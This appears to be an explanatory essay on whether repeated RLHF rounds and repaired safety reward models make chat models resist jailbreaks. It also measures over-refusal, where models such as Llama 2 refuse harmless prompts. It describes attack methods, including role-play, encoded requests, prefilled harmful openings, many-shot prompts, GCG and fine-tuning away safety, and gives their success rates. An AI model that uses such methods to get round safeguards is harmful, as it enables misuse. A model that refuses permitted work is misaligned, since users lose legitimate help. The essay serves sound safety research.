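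The full repair has two stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the reward model on general data mixed with pairs of safe and harmful answers to the attacks that had fooled it. They then trained the policy against the repaired reward model, using the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. In a separate comparison, they skipped the first stage and trained the policy against the original reward model.

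The table gives the safety rate, the share of answers that a judging model rates as completely safe. StrongREJECT and HarmBench are public benchmarks that ARES did not use for training.

| Training after the initial RLHF | Safety samples | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| ARES attacks, policy only | 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ARES attacks, reward model first | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
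| General safety data, reward model first | 10,800 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With the reward model repaired first, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6% to 3% on StrongREJECT and from 14% to 5% on HarmBench. The judge counts only a complete refusal as fully safe, so a policy that refused more would score higher. But both versions refused harmless requests at similar rates, 9% and 10%.

The full repair used 4,000 samples, while the policy-only repair used 3,000. Liang and colleagues also ran the full repair with 2,000 samples. It scored 0.91 on HarmBench, still 5 points better than the policy-only repair, so the extra samples can't explain the whole advantage. The two datasets may still have differed in their mix of attacks. A cleaner experiment would have used identical prompts and changed only the reward model.

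The figures for the full repair seem fairly stable, since a second run with a different attacker model scored 0.96 on both benchmarks. The judge also looks reliable on the attacks it rated during the search. In a sample of 100 answers, three security researchers agreed with all of its safe labels and 96% of its unsafe ones. But Liang and colleagues didn't repeat the policy-only version with a different attacker, so it is unclear how much of the 3-point difference on StrongREJECT is noise.

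When the researchers ran the attacker again after the full repair, the rate at which it discovered failures fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The attacker assembled its requests from the same kinds of parts as before, so the policy had trained on very similar attacks. Liang and colleagues say the remaining failures were more ambiguous, and that removing them would probably make the policy refuse too much. They didn't use the new failures for another round of training, so ARES tested only one repair, not repeated rounds.

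The experiment also used a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety, so it can support retraining but can't show whether separate models are needed. Its policy had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than current chat models, which may be better at recognizing the purpose of a disguised request.

### Dividing the credit

In the ARES results, the full repair raised the safety rate on StrongREJECT by 18 points. Training the policy on new attacks with the old reward model raised it by 15, which leaves 3 points for the repaired reward model. On HarmBench, the full repair added 20 points and training with the old reward model added 11, which leaves 9. The repaired reward model's share of the gain is therefore roughly a sixth on StrongREJECT and a little under half on HarmBench, though the thousand additional samples probably account for some of that share.

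The choice of attacks mattered about as much as the repair of the reward model. When Liang and colleagues had the attacker pick its components uniformly at random, instead of favouring those that had worked, the full repair scored 0.91 on StrongREJECT and 0.88 on HarmBench. Better attacks added 6 and 7 points, compared with 3 and 9 for the better reward model. Retraining the reward model on general safety data, with more than three times as many samples, did little better than leaving it unchanged and training the policy on well-chosen attacks. The scores were equal on StrongREJECT and 2 points apart on HarmBench. The attacks and data used in retraining seem to matter more than retraining itself.

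The two causes also overlap, because the repaired reward model was trained on the new attacks. Without them, its developer would have had no examples of the disguises it had missed. A new reward model can do little about jailbreaks without new prompts, though MART and SEAS show that new prompts can help on their own.

The reward model may still matter more in later rounds. Suppose red-teamers find 100 prompts that draw harmful answers, and the current reward model detects the harm in 80 of the answers. Training on all 100 prompts can correct up to 80 failures, but it reinforces the other 20. If the next round uses the same reward model, most of the remaining old failures will be ones it can't detect, and more training will reinforce them further. Correcting the reward model then helps more than finding another 80 prompts of the kind it already scores correctly.

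How soon that point comes depends on the reward model a developer starts with. The one in ARES was already good, so it could correct most failures without being repaired. With a weaker reward model, the repair would probably have made a larger difference. MART's results fit this account, since it left its reward models unchanged, most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and people still found harmful answers after the fourth.

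The second premise therefore has some support, but mostly from one repair of one small model. There is much stronger evidence that new attacks make a policy safer, and they probably account for most of the fall in harmful answers over the first few rounds. The Llama 2 and Safe RLHF developers updated the attacks and the reward models together, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to the reward models.

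## Whether the protection reaches unseen attacks

Most of the tests of repeated rounds used attacks that resembled the ones in training, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed three explanations for why safety training may not carry over to new attacks, each backed by experiments on the chat models of the time.

### Abilities that safety training doesn't cover

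*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first is competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, so an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the first two aims. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns many abilities in pretraining, such as reading text in unusual encodings, but safety training covers far fewer kinds of prompt, so the model may answer a harmful request in a form that only pretraining covered.

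"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both leading models at the time, on 32 harmful requests drawn from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows how often each kind of attack got an answer.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
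| Most successful combination of techniques | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

To test the first explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the crucial wording of two attacks with something harmless. The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other, so the attacks seem to have worked because of the conflict that the original wording created.

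The Claude results bear most directly on retraining. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and all the role-play attacks failed. But other attacks succeeded on all 32 requests. If Anthropic did train against role play, the training worked on that type of attack and did little against the others. Claude also refused a harmless request placed in the same role-play prompts, so it may have learned to refuse the role-play format more than the harmful content.

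The last row of the table describes a fairly weak attacker, who tries a fixed list of attacks and learns nothing from failures. A list of three attacks was nearly as effective. Of 317 further requests that both models refused when asked plainly, at least one of the three attacks succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

A more capable model can be easier to jailbreak. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand the encoded requests, so that attack got an answer only 3% of the time. GPT-4 could read them and often complied. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", in which safety mechanisms are as sophisticated as the model they protect. The same should hold for a safety reward model, which can't sensibly score an encoded answer it can't read. This is a good reason to build a new reward model from a copy of each new generation of chat model, as Meta's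 practice allows, instead of keeping an old one for years.

Separate reward models let a developer choose how much safety counts against helpfulness, but the policy is still trained on both, so the two objectives can still compete. The KL penalty adds a third objective, which is to stay close to the starting model. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason why the conflict is built into RLHF and won't disappear with more data or larger models.

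*Jailbroken* found that combinations of simple techniques were the strongest attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed together, and reports that its compound attacks confirm mismatched generalisation. A developer who adds each new attack separately to the next round of retraining may therefore leave combinations of attacks uncovered, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques.

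### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A model can also pass a safety test when training has changed very little of its behaviour. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

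Those openings are enough to make even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues forced its answers to start with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help.

The weakness follows from how a language model assigns probability to an answer:

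P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose a trained model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts but, having started, finishes it 90% of the time. It would complete a harmful answer in only 0.009% of attempts, which would look excellent in testing. But an attacker who could supply the opening would succeed 90% of the time. When Qi and colleagues gave the Llama 2 chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

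Retraining the reward model may not reveal a weakness to unseen attacks, because the reward model scores only answers that the policy writes itself. Once the policy opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, even a perfect reward model has almost no harmful openings to penalise. A new round with fresh answers from the latest policy has the same problem, unless somebody supplies prompts that still draw harmful openings.

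Qi and colleagues tried a direct remedy. They wrote 256 training examples in which the answer to a harmful request begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary instructions and fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on the mixture, without a reward model. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
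| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The last four rows are among the better evidence that protection can extend to unseen attacks. The training examples contained no GCG prompts and no changes to the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, yet both attacks became much less effective. Like the training examples, both attacks work largely by getting the model past its usual refusal. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

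However, the GCG results may overstate how well the fix works. GCG usually searches for a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely, which is the weakness that Qi and colleagues had fixed. An attacker who knew about the fix would search for something else.

Two later studies support the basic idea. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed the words of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO did. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models were better at resisting supplied openings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even while the model keeps writing it. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore have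 the information it needs to stop without using it, and better safety scores are only one way to make it use that information.

### Attacks that grow with the prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this by filling a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On the tasks tested with Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently.

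The attack's strength followed a regular pattern. With n examples in the prompt, the average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer was:

−log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. C sets where the attack starts, α sets how quickly it improves with more examples, and K sets a floor on the value. Safety training could protect the model by raising C, lowering α or raising K, with very different consequences.

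In an invented case with K at zero, C at 8 and α at 0.5, the value falls to 1, a probability of about 37%, when the prompt contains 64 examples. If training doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 256 examples to reach the same value. If training halves α to 0.25 and leaves C at 8, the attacker needs 4,096. If α were zero, adding examples would not lower the value.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised C and left α roughly unchanged. They then trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0 against the attack directly, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts in RLHF with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples so that the reward model would penalise harmful answers to them. Again, the attack started from a worse position but improved with extra examples as fast as before. Changing the share of such prompts, up to half of the mixture, made no qualitative difference.

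This experiment resembles a round of retraining in which red-teamers add a new attack. The policy became more resistant to the attack it had trained on, but not to arbitrarily longer versions of it. Anil and colleagues did not retrain the reward model, and a better one might have done more. But the reward model seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, since supervised fine-tuning on harmless answers, which uses no reward model, also left α largely unaffected.

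Later work has softened the conclusion. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal. This did flatten the slope, in some cases to zero, and the gain held on two sets of harmful questions excluded from training. With 48 examples in the prompt, fine-tuning almost eliminated successful attacks. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

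The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 49 harmful exchanges and tested with at most 48, so they never tested an attack longer than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that on one of their datasets the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, which would require a prompt four times longer than their model could take.

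Such predictions depend on the shape of the curve, which is also uncertain. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) reports that curves that level off at both ends fit in-context learning better than a plain power law does. Anil and colleagues' warning about ever longer prompts could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on where a given model's curve levels off.

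### Llama 2 after its release

Llama 2's chat models are a natural test case, because Meta trained them with separate reward models, in rounds, and published the weights. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, using the same set of harmful requests and the same way of judging the answers. Llama 2's chat models were comparatively resistant. Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness was independent of model size, so size doesn't explain this resistance.

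A comparison of finished models can't show which part of Meta's training made its model resistant. The training also included adversarial prompts and context distillation, and some of the resistance may come from the model's frequent refusals. No attack or defence in *HarmBench* was effective in every case, so a model's average score also doesn't show which attacks work on it.

Attackers with access to the weights did much better than the comparison suggests. In Qi and colleagues' results, two attacks on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, as Meta released it, succeeded more than 65% of the time on one test set. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates to its weights, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Someone who can retrain the model doesn't need a clever prompt, and no reward model Meta used could have prevented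 the retraining.

Exact attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues showed that changing only the number of tokens a model writes before the test stops could alter the measured success rate by up to 30%. But such differences in testing cannot explain the large gap between Llama 2's good record against ready-made attacks and its failures against attacks fitted to it.

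### Defences that trained on known attacks

Llama 2 was not unusual in this respect. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, three of which fine-tuned a model on examples of attacks. The developers of those three had hoped that varied enough examples would also protect against unseen attacks. None of the 12 defences was robust to an attacker who adapted to it.

RPO shows how a defence fitted to known attacks can block particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. It searches for an instruction that blocks jailbreaks found earlier, and adds it to every prompt. New attacks tuned to RPO reached success rates of 96% with one search method and 98% with another. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked against RPO or two similar defences and the kinds that worked with no defence.

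People are still the hardest attackers to defend against. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, human participants succeeded in every scenario, while the ready-made attacks succeeded in none. Nasr and colleagues also point out that researchers often test a defence with a standard automated attack without adapting the attack to that defence, which is a fair criticism of the GCG figures above.

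Unlike these published defences, which stay fixed, retraining in rounds lets a developer respond to each new attack. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer finds attacks before outsiders do. In the SEAS experiment, the newest attacker still usually beat the newest policy. However, training on GPT-Red's attacks gave GPT-5.6 some protection against attacks it had not seen.

### Filters and monitors

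A developer who can't make the model robust can add defences around it, such as a filter. Mazeika and colleagues call these system-level defences, as opposed to model-level ones such as RLHF. A filter has two practical advantages over retraining the policy. The developer can update the filter soon after somebody reports a new attack, and the update doesn't change how the model answers everyone else's questions. DeepSeek's filter reduced R1's unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts by more than most rounds of training have.

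Mazeika and colleagues note that a jailbroken model can help its user evade an output filter, for instance by encoding the answer, so they recommend combining filters with safety training. Wei and colleagues add that a filter running on a weaker model may miss content that the stronger model can interpret.

Newer monitors check more than the text that users see. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend checking a model's private reasoning, where a plan to comply may be readable even if the final answer is encoded. They also recommend classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes, using signals like those in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Simple warnings can also help. When Anil and colleagues placed them before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples, the success rate fell from 61% to 2%, though they had not yet measured the effect on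 ordinary use.

A safety reward model could work as an output filter, since it already scores finished answers. Retraining it would then protect users immediately, without first retraining the policy. However, running a second large model on every answer would take more compute.

None of this helps much once the weights are public. *Security Stress Test*, an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that an older jailbreak worked without modification on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek can fix its own service but can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

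### What the 2026 measurements cover

By 2026, independent testers were regularly publishing jailbreak results for the leading models, but most tested the commercial products with the companies' filters in place.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each of four leading products. They assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 known techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

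| Product tested in July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In 2023, combinations of simple techniques broke the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI almost every time, so the two zeros are a real change. The change is also recent, because FAR.AI still found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

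But the results show almost nothing about reward models. Timm and colleagues accessed all four products through the companies' own interfaces, with any filters running, and they link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, so safety training may have contributed a lot or very little.

They also left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, because such searches would have cost too much at this scale. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

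Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5. Whatever its developer changed, the improvement didn't extend to the other four areas, including explosives and hacking, where Grok 4.5 had as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes attackers who adapt, because the company runs public red-teaming contests. In November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Rates by model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On Gray Swan's test of requests about biological weapons, attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are for safeguards as a whole, and the tracker's headline rates don't separate refusals by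 the model from blocks by a filter.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything. One of its five tests uses common jailbreak techniques. The testing company runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters but reaches closed models through their developers' services, which may add filters. Filters alone could therefore explain a gap between an open and a closed model. Comparing open models with each other gets closer to the effect of safety training, but their developers use different data, starting models and methods as well as different reward models.

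For closed models, the most direct evidence comes from the developers. OpenAI's jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra, run without filters and partly with an unfamiliar attacker's prompts, is close to an ideal test of whether protection reaches unseen attacks, although nobody adapted the prompts to Astra's answers. OpenAI also reports that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol over longer interactions, and that it retested Astra on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which helps catch any loss of old protection as new protection is added. However, we can't determine from these tests how much Astra's reward models contributed.

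### What a higher price buys

Even if no chat model withstands every attacker, a developer can still aim to make attacks slow and difficult. Gray Swan's rates illustrate the possible gain. If each message had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about six messages for an even chance of breaking a model with a rate of 11.4%, and about 230 for one with a rate of 0.3%. The longer attempt gives the developer far more opportunity to notice the account and close it, and discourages people with little patience or skill. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the November contest broke any model, though some of the others may barely have tried.

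Specialists report the same trend. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies measured progress by how long his team needed to attack a model, and concluded that some safeguards were improving a lot, although all remained vulnerable. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, had been fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently.

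Measuring safety by the cost of finding a jailbreak has two problems. The first person to find a jailbreak pays the full cost, but anyone who copies it pays almost nothing, so a high cost protects a model only if the developer can detect and block the attack quickly. Attackers can also switch to another model. FAR.AI estimates the cost at more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $58 for Grok 4.5, and a person who wants dangerous information will choose the model that is cheaper to jailbreak if it is capable enough.

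Making attacks take more effort is still useful despite both objections, because a developer can patch a hosted product and the most capable models are often the ones that matter most for serious misuse. By this more modest standard, the third premise partly holds. Safety training can protect against new attacks that exploit a weakness it has already fixed, as Qi and colleagues' examples did against GCG, but attacks that exploit a different weakness have repeatedly succeeded.

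## Whether the gain is only more refusing

A model that refuses more of everything will also resist more jailbreaks. The fourth premise, however, requires the model to become more accurate at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses any that scores above a cut-off. Harmless requests that look dangerous score 0 on average, and disguised harmful ones score 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer can make the model refuse more harmful requests by lowering the cut-off, or by improving the model's judgement so that harmful requests score higher.

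| Version of the model | Average score of harmful requests | Cut-off | Attack success rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Lower cut-off | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Better judgement | 3 | 2 | 16% | 2% |

The two changes lower the attack success rate equally, so only the false refusals show which one the developer made. A standard measure called d′ (d-prime) recovers the distance between the two averages from the two refusal rates:

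d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For the lower cut-off, z(0.84) is 1 and z(0.16) is −1, so d′ is still 2. Real refusals don't follow neat bell curves, so d′ is only a rough guide, but it helps distinguish better judgement from more caution.

### Labels that taught only what to avoid

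Anthropic's early policies had become too cautious, recommending therapy at any sign of displeasure. To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared the reward scores of the policy's answers with those of the answers in their human preference data. On red-team prompts, the policy scored near the top of the range for harmlessness, where the data contained few examples. Its helpfulness scores were well within the normal range and probably had room to rise. They expected such a policy to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

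The labels contributed to this because crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two answers. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and one answer gives a detailed plan while the other gives a vague one. The detailed plan is labeled as worse, but neither answer shows what a good reply would be. The reward model can learn that less help is better, and it would then score a flat refusal highest. More rounds of such labels would strengthen that preference.

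Bai and colleagues planned to have workers choose the best answer instead. In early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply, and they often made mistakes. Workers would therefore need clearer instructions for the new labelling.

### Llama 2's false refusals

Touvron and colleagues measured false refusals in the models they had trained with increasing amounts of safety data. They used a classifier to detect refusals on ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained alarming words. One asked for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet.

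False refusals rose from 0.006% to about 0.05% on the ordinary prompts (from one to eight) and from 15% to 27% on the borderline prompts. The average helpfulness score stayed the same throughout, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the increase.

Rounds of retraining that add safety data could raise false refusals in the same way, unless the developer also adds harmless prompts that look dangerous.

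Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 2 independently in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They read every answer themselves and counted partial refusals separately. The table shows only full refusals, and d′ is calculated from those.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | d′ |
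|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 70B without a system prompt | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.7 |

Llama 2's system prompt mostly made the model more cautious. It raised the refusal rate by 2 points on unsafe prompts and 24 points on safe ones, while d′ barely changed. So most of the notorious refusals came from the system prompt rather than the reward models, and Meta removed the prompt after this and other criticism. Even without it, Llama 2 refused more than twice as many safe prompts as GPT-4, and it did not refuse more of the unsafe ones.

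Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to particular words. With its system prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of 25 prompts set in a safe context, such as one asking how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, even though it usually recognised the context. A rule based on words is also a poor defence against jailbreaks, because a disguised request may not contain the words that trigger it.

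Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have since used XSTest on their own models, according to Bocconi University, where some of the test's creators work. The test is limited to single English questions, and its unsafe prompts are plain requests, not jailbreaks. Röttger and colleagues say that a bad result reveals a specific weakness, but a good result doesn't prove that a model is strong in general.

### What the ARES repair cost in refusals

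ARES is the most direct test of the fourth premise because Liang and colleagues measured false refusals with and without the repaired reward model. They trained both the reward model and the policy on data that included FalseReject, a dataset meant to reduce over-refusal, and also ran the full repair without that dataset.

| Training | StrongREJECT answers not fully safe | XSTest false refusals | d′ |
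|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 21% | 7% | 2.3 |
| ARES attacks, original reward model | 6% | 9% | 2.9 |
| ARES attacks, repaired reward model | 3% | 10% | 3.2 |
| Same, without FalseReject | 1% | 19% | 3.2 |

The full repair raised false refusals by only 3 percentage points, so most of the safety gain came from better distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The developer's released chat model refused 11% of the harmless prompts, slightly more than the repaired model. Repairing the reward model also seems to have improved this distinction more than using the new attacks alone, especially on HarmBench, though the extra training samples may explain part of the improvement.

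By contrast, leaving out FalseReject cut unsafe answers by another 2 points but almost doubled false refusals and left d′ unchanged. The model had become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This version would look like the best if a paper reported only the safety score.

The choice of attacks affects false refusals too. Liang and colleagues also trained policies on attacks from three other automated red-teaming methods, keeping the original reward model each time. These policies refused 13% to 19% of harmless prompts, while the one trained on ARES attacks refused 9%, and they were less safe on both jailbreak benchmarks. Liang and colleagues implemented these methods themselves, so other versions might do better, but the results show that a safer policy doesn't have to refuse more.

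So the fourth premise holds for this one repair of a small model, as long as the developer trains on both attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them.

### The price of the last failures

Liang and colleagues argue that if developers removed the last failures, which the ARES attacker found in 4.3% of its attempts, the harm from added refusals would outweigh the gain in safety.

The bell-curve example shows why this is plausible. If harmful requests score 3 on average, lowering the cut-off from 2 to 1 reduces successful attacks from 16% to 2% but raises false refusals from 2% to 16%. Lowering it again, to 0, stops only the last 2% of attacks but raises false refusals to 50%, so each further gain in safety adds more false refusals than the one before.

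However, that reasoning assumes that the model's judgement stays the same, and retraining is meant to improve it. Liang and colleagues based their argument on reading the remaining failures, not on an experiment. The result without FalseReject gives some support, since the last 2 points of safety came with 9 more points of false refusals. But that result came from removing data on harmless requests, not from training on the remaining failures. Some of those failures may be clear cases of harm that another round could fix with few extra false refusals.

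A failure rate of 4.3% also means that an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed. Whether to accept that risk depends on the possible harm. Preventing a rude joke does not justify refusing thousands of questions, but preventing detailed help with a biological weapon might. Röttger and colleagues also think some false refusals are reasonable if they make a model significantly safer. For instance, a model might refuse some requests for violence in fictional settings to block simple jailbreaks.

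Anthropic has accepted very high refusal rates in a few fields, where it uses filters outside the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. In some tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which makes the refusals less disruptive for the user. Anthropic later made the filters for Claude Fable 5.1 less likely to block harmless requests, but kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking. A filter can limit extra caution to the most dangerous subjects, which is harder to do by training the whole model to refuse more.

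### Whether separate scores reduce false refusals

Separate safety and helpfulness scores make a false refusal easier to detect. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. The model trained on half of the safety data played along, and its reply scored 0.44 for safety and 0.81 for helpfulness. The model trained on all of the safety data declined and lectured the user about respect, and its reply scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness.

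The lecture scores higher than the playful answer on safety but much lower on helpfulness. Under Llama 2's gate, the playful answer would earn the higher reward if the prompt had no risk tag (0.81 against 0.04), but the lecture would win if it had one (0.70 against 0.44). Separate scores therefore help only if the rule for combining them gives helpfulness enough weight on harmless prompts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, tested a rule designed to do that. Their method, Beacon, takes separate scores for safety, utility and honesty from one existing reward model. For a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score. For a harmless one, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. If a refusal of a harmless request scores 0.98 for safety, 0.10 for utility and 0.60 for honesty, its reward is 0.56, while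 a good answer that scores 0.90 on all three gets 0.90.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. DirectRefusal fine-tunes the model on refusals, and GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The d′ calculation counts every answer that was not harmful as a refusal.

| Training | Harmful answers on HarmBench | XSTest false refusals | d′ |
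|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 0.4% | 3.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 37.6% | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 1.2% | 4.0 |

DirectRefusal made the model safer by making it refuse more, and the model's judgement became much worse. Beacon greatly reduced harmful answers and barely increased false refusals. Four automated jailbreak methods had an average success rate of 1.3% against Beacon, compared with 11.8% against GRPO.

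Beacon also trains on examples of safe answers and limits how far the policy can move on harmless prompts, so its results don't come from the reward rule alone. When Chen and colleagues removed only that rule, false refusals rose from 1.2% to 7.8%. Removing only the limit raised them to 6.6%, and removing both raised them to 14.4%. The rule clearly helped, but it used separate scores from a single reward model, so this result is no reason to train two models.

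Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also improved the balance. Their method, SEAR, rewards a small model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning and separately for giving a safe final answer. They tested it with two kinds of automated jailbreak and three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and combined the results into one score:

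combined score = √((share of attacks resisted² + share of harmless prompts answered²) / 2)

SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a simpler version that rewarded only the final answer. The scoring formula penalizes excessive refusals only lightly, since a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. Like SEAR, the simpler version used different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, so SEAR's advantage came from how it rewarded the reasoning, not from separating safety and helpfulness.

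Other work found less room for improvement. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a strong negative relationship between safety and helpfulness across all its training set-ups, with one accounting for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once only produced a result that fit the same trade-off. Yet simple strategies, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting, could score well on both. The limit may therefore come from the training method, direct preference optimisation, rather than the task.

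*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) fine-tuned models to work with a filter, and the outcome depended on the type of request. Answers to jailbreak prompts generally became less harmful and more helpful, although the gain in helpfulness was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons. On plainly harmful prompts, the larger models became both less harmful and less helpful. The drop in helpfulness is not necessarily a failure, since a good answer to such a prompt may offer little help.

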